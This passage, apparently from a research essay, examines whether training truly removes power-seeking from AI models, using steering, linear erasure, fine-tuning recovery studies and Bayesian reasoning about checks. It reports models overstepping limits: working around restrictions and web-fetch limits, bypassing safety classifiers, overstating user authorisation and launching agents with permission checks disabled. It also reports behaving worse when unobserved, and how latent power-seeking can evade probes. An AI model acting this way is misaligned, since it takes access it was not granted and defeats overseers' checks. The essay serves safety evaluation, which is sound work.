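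The fifth step is easy to misread. Suppose v·h averaged 6 before the original model took power and 1 before its other choices, and it now stays near 1. The developer adds 5v to bring it back to 6. If the model starts taking power again, its later layers still respond to v, so the low reading in step 3 was informative. But this also means the tendency is dormant, not removed, and anything that raises v·h could revive it.

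If adding v has no effect, training may have removed whatever made v affect the model's choices, or the model may now seek power through a different direction. In the second case, the low reading in step 3 doesn't show that power-seeking is gone. The developer also needs to compare the result with that of steering a model that never sought power, since steering can make a model do many things it has no tendency to do.

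Training away power-seeking should leave the model's concept of power intact. The trained model should still explain why a coup succeeded, rank scenarios by power about as accurately as before, and detect when another AI system is taking control of something it shouldn't. If it can't, a low reading along v may only mean that the model no longer recognises an offer of power. The developer should therefore find a second direction for the concept. Readings along it should stay the same while readings along v fall.

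### What linear erasure guarantees

The search for a replacement direction could end with no probe finding anything. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves exactly when this happens for linear probes. A linear probe can do no better than giving every input the same answer if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss, such as the log loss researchers normally train probes with.

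The proof in one direction relies on the loss being convex, which means that a linear probe's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class's average activation. So the probe can't do better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the replaced activations are all identical, and the probe can't tell the classes apart. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe that starts from a fixed answer can always reduce its log loss by shifting its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

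The theorem leads to a method for erasing a concept, which is to make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·g)] g

Here μ is the average of all the activations, g is the difference between the two class averages, and w is Σ⁻¹g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The method measures the concept along w and subtracts the result along g, whereas ordinary ablation uses one direction for both.

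In the earlier example of two numbers that are higher in good situations, g is (1, 4) and w is (100, 1), the direction that logistic regression found. If the classes are the same size, the average good situation is at μ + (0.5, 2). Its reading along w, measured from μ, is 52. This is half of w·g, which is 104, so the method subtracts half of g and moves the average to μ. It moves the average bad situation to μ as well. Removing everything along g, measured from μ, would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change to the activations would be about 8.0 instead of 4.4.

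The guarantee covers only linear probes. For example, a model might be working on either the payroll or a server when it comes across a password for one of them. The first coordinate of its activations is 1 for the payroll task and −1 for the server task. The second is 1 for the payroll password and −1 for the server password. The model takes the password only when it is useful for the task.

| Activations | Product of the coordinates | Choice |
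|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | Takes the password |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | Takes the password |
| (1, −1) | −1 | Leaves it |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | Leaves it |

If the four cases are equally common, the average is (0, 0) both when the model takes the password and when it leaves it. Logistic regression would therefore give both coordinates a weight of zero and find nothing. Yet the product of the coordinates predicts the choice every time, and a later layer of the model could easily compute something equivalent. For example, the absolute value of the sum is 2 when the password is useful and 0 when it isn't. (A straight line can still classify three of the four points correctly, because accuracy is not a convex loss.)

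A pure planner might look like this to a linear probe. The activations contain the task and the opportunity, and the decision to take power depends on how they fit together. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that even if no probe of a given type can detect a concept, the model may still use it unless probes of that type are expressive enough compared with the model. They also cite evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, so linear erasure may often be enough in practice. A developer could also train nonlinear probes, but these can pick up patterns that the model never uses.

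### Behaviour that returns by another route

Training can suppress a behaviour while leaving intact the internal mechanisms that produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small and already old model, and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely.

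Each layer of the model contains a block whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + …. Each weight m depends on how well the current activations h match a "key" vector k paired with that o, as measured by h·k. Lee and colleagues found several o vectors that made toxic words more likely. Training lowered the model's toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. It made many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted h away from the keys paired with these vectors.

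Suppose, for illustration, that h·k was 2 before training and 0.2 afterwards. Multiplying k by 10 would bring it back to 2. When Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven toxic keys by 10, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training, and the model's general ability to predict text was unaffected.

If training against power-seeking works the same way, the trained model would still contain most of what it needs to seek power. It would pass step 3 because the tendency would be inactive, but the effect of the training would be easy to reverse. However, toxicity in GPT-2 is mostly a matter of which words come next, and a decision to take control of a budget may depend on much more of the network.

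Behaviour can also return after someone edits the model directly. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five open models to remove or weaken the direction for refusal. To remove it completely, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the activations with W − ddᵀW, where d is the refusal direction, so that the matrix's output had no component along d. They then trained the models further on ordinary data and measured how often the models refused 100 harmful requests.

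| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, removed an average of 69% of the edit's effect, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning removed 2%. The two used different training data, so the table doesn't show which is safer in general.

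Fine-tuning restored the behaviour without undoing the edit. Only 0.4% of the original strength along the edited direction came back, on average across all the experiments, including those with an edit for shorter answers. The recovered refusals must therefore be produced in another way. Glass and colleagues expect that the edited direction no longer controls them, but did not test this.

The behaviour that came back in this experiment was a good one, but power-seeking could return the same way if a developer deletes its direction and then fine-tunes on a large dataset in which a few examples show people grabbing control. Confirming that the edit is still in the weights would not detect the recovered tendency, and if Glass and colleagues are right about the old direction, neither would a probe along it. The developer would need to repeat the search for a replacement and the behavioural tests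 after every later round of training.

A model can even recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics as the models answered questions. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and went back to probability. It explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of its steered replies. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering.

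Much of this seems to come from the model reading what it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic beginning of a reply, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. That doesn't explain everything, because under the same steering, text stayed on topic much better after a genuine correction than after an on-topic passage of the same length.

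This complicates the fifth step of the check. If the developer adds v and the model doesn't seek power, it might have no tendency left to revive, or it might have resisted the steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Many workplace prompts include a similar instruction, which could make resistance more common. The developer should therefore score what the model does before any correction as well as its final choice. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, so models may resist steering towards power more or less.

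### If power-seeking belongs to a shared trait

On the shared-trait view, a check for power-seeking alone is too narrow. The developer might have trained the model to decline offers of power while leaving the ruthless persona intact. Anything that brings the persona out, such as a role-playing prompt or training on insecure code, could then bring power-seeking back.

The check should therefore measure the whole persona before and after training, including deceit, cruelty, exploitation and disregard for rules. If power-seeking falls sharply and the others barely change, it could mean that the trait was separable after all, or that training has only hidden one part of the persona. To find out which, the developer could deliberately strengthen the persona in a copy of the trained model, using examples that never mention power. If the copy becomes crueller and more deceitful but still doesn't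 seek power, that is stronger evidence that power-seeking was removed. If power-seeking returns with the other traits, it was still connected to the persona.

Removing a whole persona also removes more useful qualities. Ruthless characters tend to be confident and willing to disagree with people, and a model may need both. A model without them might accept a user's mistaken diagnosis or give in immediately when negotiating on someone's behalf. The developer should measure each useful quality before and after the removal, and report any losses alongside the fall in power-seeking.

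Such losses are common when researchers steer models. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept, and measured about 12 side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematics, truthfulness and social bias. In general, the more strongly a method made the model express the concept, the worse its side effects were. No method that altered activations made the model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall.

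The side effects also tended to be worse on unfamiliar prompts, which in this study were in languages other than English. A developer who measures side effects only on prompts like those used to remove the trait will probably underestimate them. Yang and colleagues studied adding concepts. Removing a persona may have different side effects, but their results are a good reason to measure them.

### If power-seeking comes from planning

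On the planning view, checking a feature cannot prove that power-seeking is gone, because the model works out anew in each situation that power would be useful. Training could still change the model's goals so that it prefers not to take unapproved power. Whether it then takes power depends on how much doing so would help its other goals.

In the earlier example, control of the budget added 30 percentage points to the chance of finishing a project with a utility of 10, so it was worth an extra 3. Suppose training gives the model a penalty of 4 for taking the budget without approval. The model then leaves the budget alone on that project. But if another project has a utility of 20, control is worth an extra 6, and the model takes the budget. The penalty fails for any project with a utility above about 13.3, so a developer who tested only smaller projects would never see the model take the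 budget without approval.

The check therefore has to vary the model's goals, how important they are, the obstacles in its way, and its opportunities to gain power. For example, the same task could be run with a required approval granted or missing, and the way around a missing approval could be a password, a colleague's vote or a loophole in a purchasing system. The developer should also include cases where power has no use, since taking power in those cases would suggest a stored habit or a separate drive.

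Some recent incidents show why a test for power-seeking should include restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world effects. Each workaround gave Claude slightly more access than it was supposed to have, and a test without restrictions could not have revealed this behavior.

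Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports pre-release test results, describes similar behaviour. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing an independent goal. If that's right, this is the kind of behaviour the planning view predicts.

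These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks, a test of 500 such tasks would miss it about 95% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Tests with deliberate obstacles are probably much more efficient, because they focus on situations where a workaround would help.

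Even a large set of tests covers only some goals and opportunities, so it can give an upper limit on how often the model seeks power in similar situations but can't show that the model never seeks power. Completely removing planned power-seeking without changing the model's goals might also make the model worse at planning.

A very large penalty for taking power would avoid this problem, but a model that can't reliably tell when it has approval might then refuse authority that people legitimately want it to have. The developer should therefore include tasks in which the right action is to ask for more resources, or to accept them when a manager offers. A successfully trained model should still notice that the budget would help, and ask for it instead of taking it.

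If training works by adding a penalty or a rule, the restraint might have its own representation even though power-seeking doesn't. Researchers could then check whether the restraint is active when the model has an opportunity to take power. That check would be useful for monitoring, but removing the restraint would bring the power-seeking back, just as ablating the refusal direction makes models comply with harmful requests.

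### What system cards check in 2026

In its system cards, Anthropic uses interpretability partly to test whether its other evidence is reliable. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts its analysis of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms. The main evidence about alignment comes from automated behavioural audits, monitoring of internal use and reviews of training data. No heading in the table of contents mentions power-seeking, but a test for it could be under a broader one, such as concerning behaviour at the model's own initiative.

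Researchers can use interpretability to make a model less aware that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes results from that model's system card. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness, the model cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and harmful system prompts. Results on most other evaluations changed little.

This could mean that the model behaves somewhat worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Anthropic also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the question would make the model worse at recognising misuse in real use too. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be hard to test which explanation is right. The steering reduced the model's statements about being tested more than its unspoken awareness, so the model may still have recognised some tests.

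The same technique could help a developer check for power-seeking under any of the three views. It requires a good enough direction for evaluation awareness, but not a power-seeking direction. The developer could use it while varying goals, obstacles and opportunities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also relies on more than one check. It argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both unknown and pervasive, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. It deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists as a limitation that some forms of it may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Planned power-seeking would be hard to detect because it depends on the context.

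Anthropic also seems to have last changed its risk estimate because of how the models behaved, rather than because of anything found inside them. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps it at "low".

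### How much a pass should raise confidence

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of view matters. Suppose the developer runs the feature check for a separate representation, and the model passes. All the inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- Before the check, the probability that training removed the propensity is 50%.
- If the propensity is gone, the model passes 95% of the time.
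- If it remains, the model passes with probability q, which depends on the view.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the propensity is gone after a pass is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q)

On the separate-representation view, the check targets the right representation, so q might be 10%. On the planning view, the check may detect nothing even in a model that still seeks power, so q might be 90%. For someone who gives the two views equal weight, q is the average, 50%.

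| Assumption | q | Probability of removal after a pass | Probability of removal after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate representation | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Planning | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Equal weight on both | 50% | 66% | 9% |

On the first assumption, a pass is strong evidence that power-seeking has been removed, with a probability of 90%. On the second, the planning view, a pass is almost no evidence, and the probability is 51%. If the two assumptions start with equal weight, the probability of removal after a pass is 66%. This is lower than the 71% average because a pass is more likely on the planning view and so raises that view's probability from 50% to about 64%. On the shared-trait view, the probability of removal could be anywhere between 51% and 90%, depending on how much of the persona the check covers.

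A failed feature check is more useful than a pass to someone who is unsure which view is right. If they give both views equal weight, a failure lowers their probability of removal from 50% to 9%. The check is therefore worth running even if a pass would be fairly weak evidence of removal.

Adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. Suppose the model also passes a behavioural check that varies goals, obstacles and opportunities. If, on either view, a model without the propensity passes this check 95% of the time and a model with it passes 30% of the time, the probability that the propensity has been removed rises from 66% to about 86%.

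That figure assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. They may not, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in both, and its activations could look harmless for the same reason. If every model that passes the first check also passes the second, the probability stays at 66% after the second pass.
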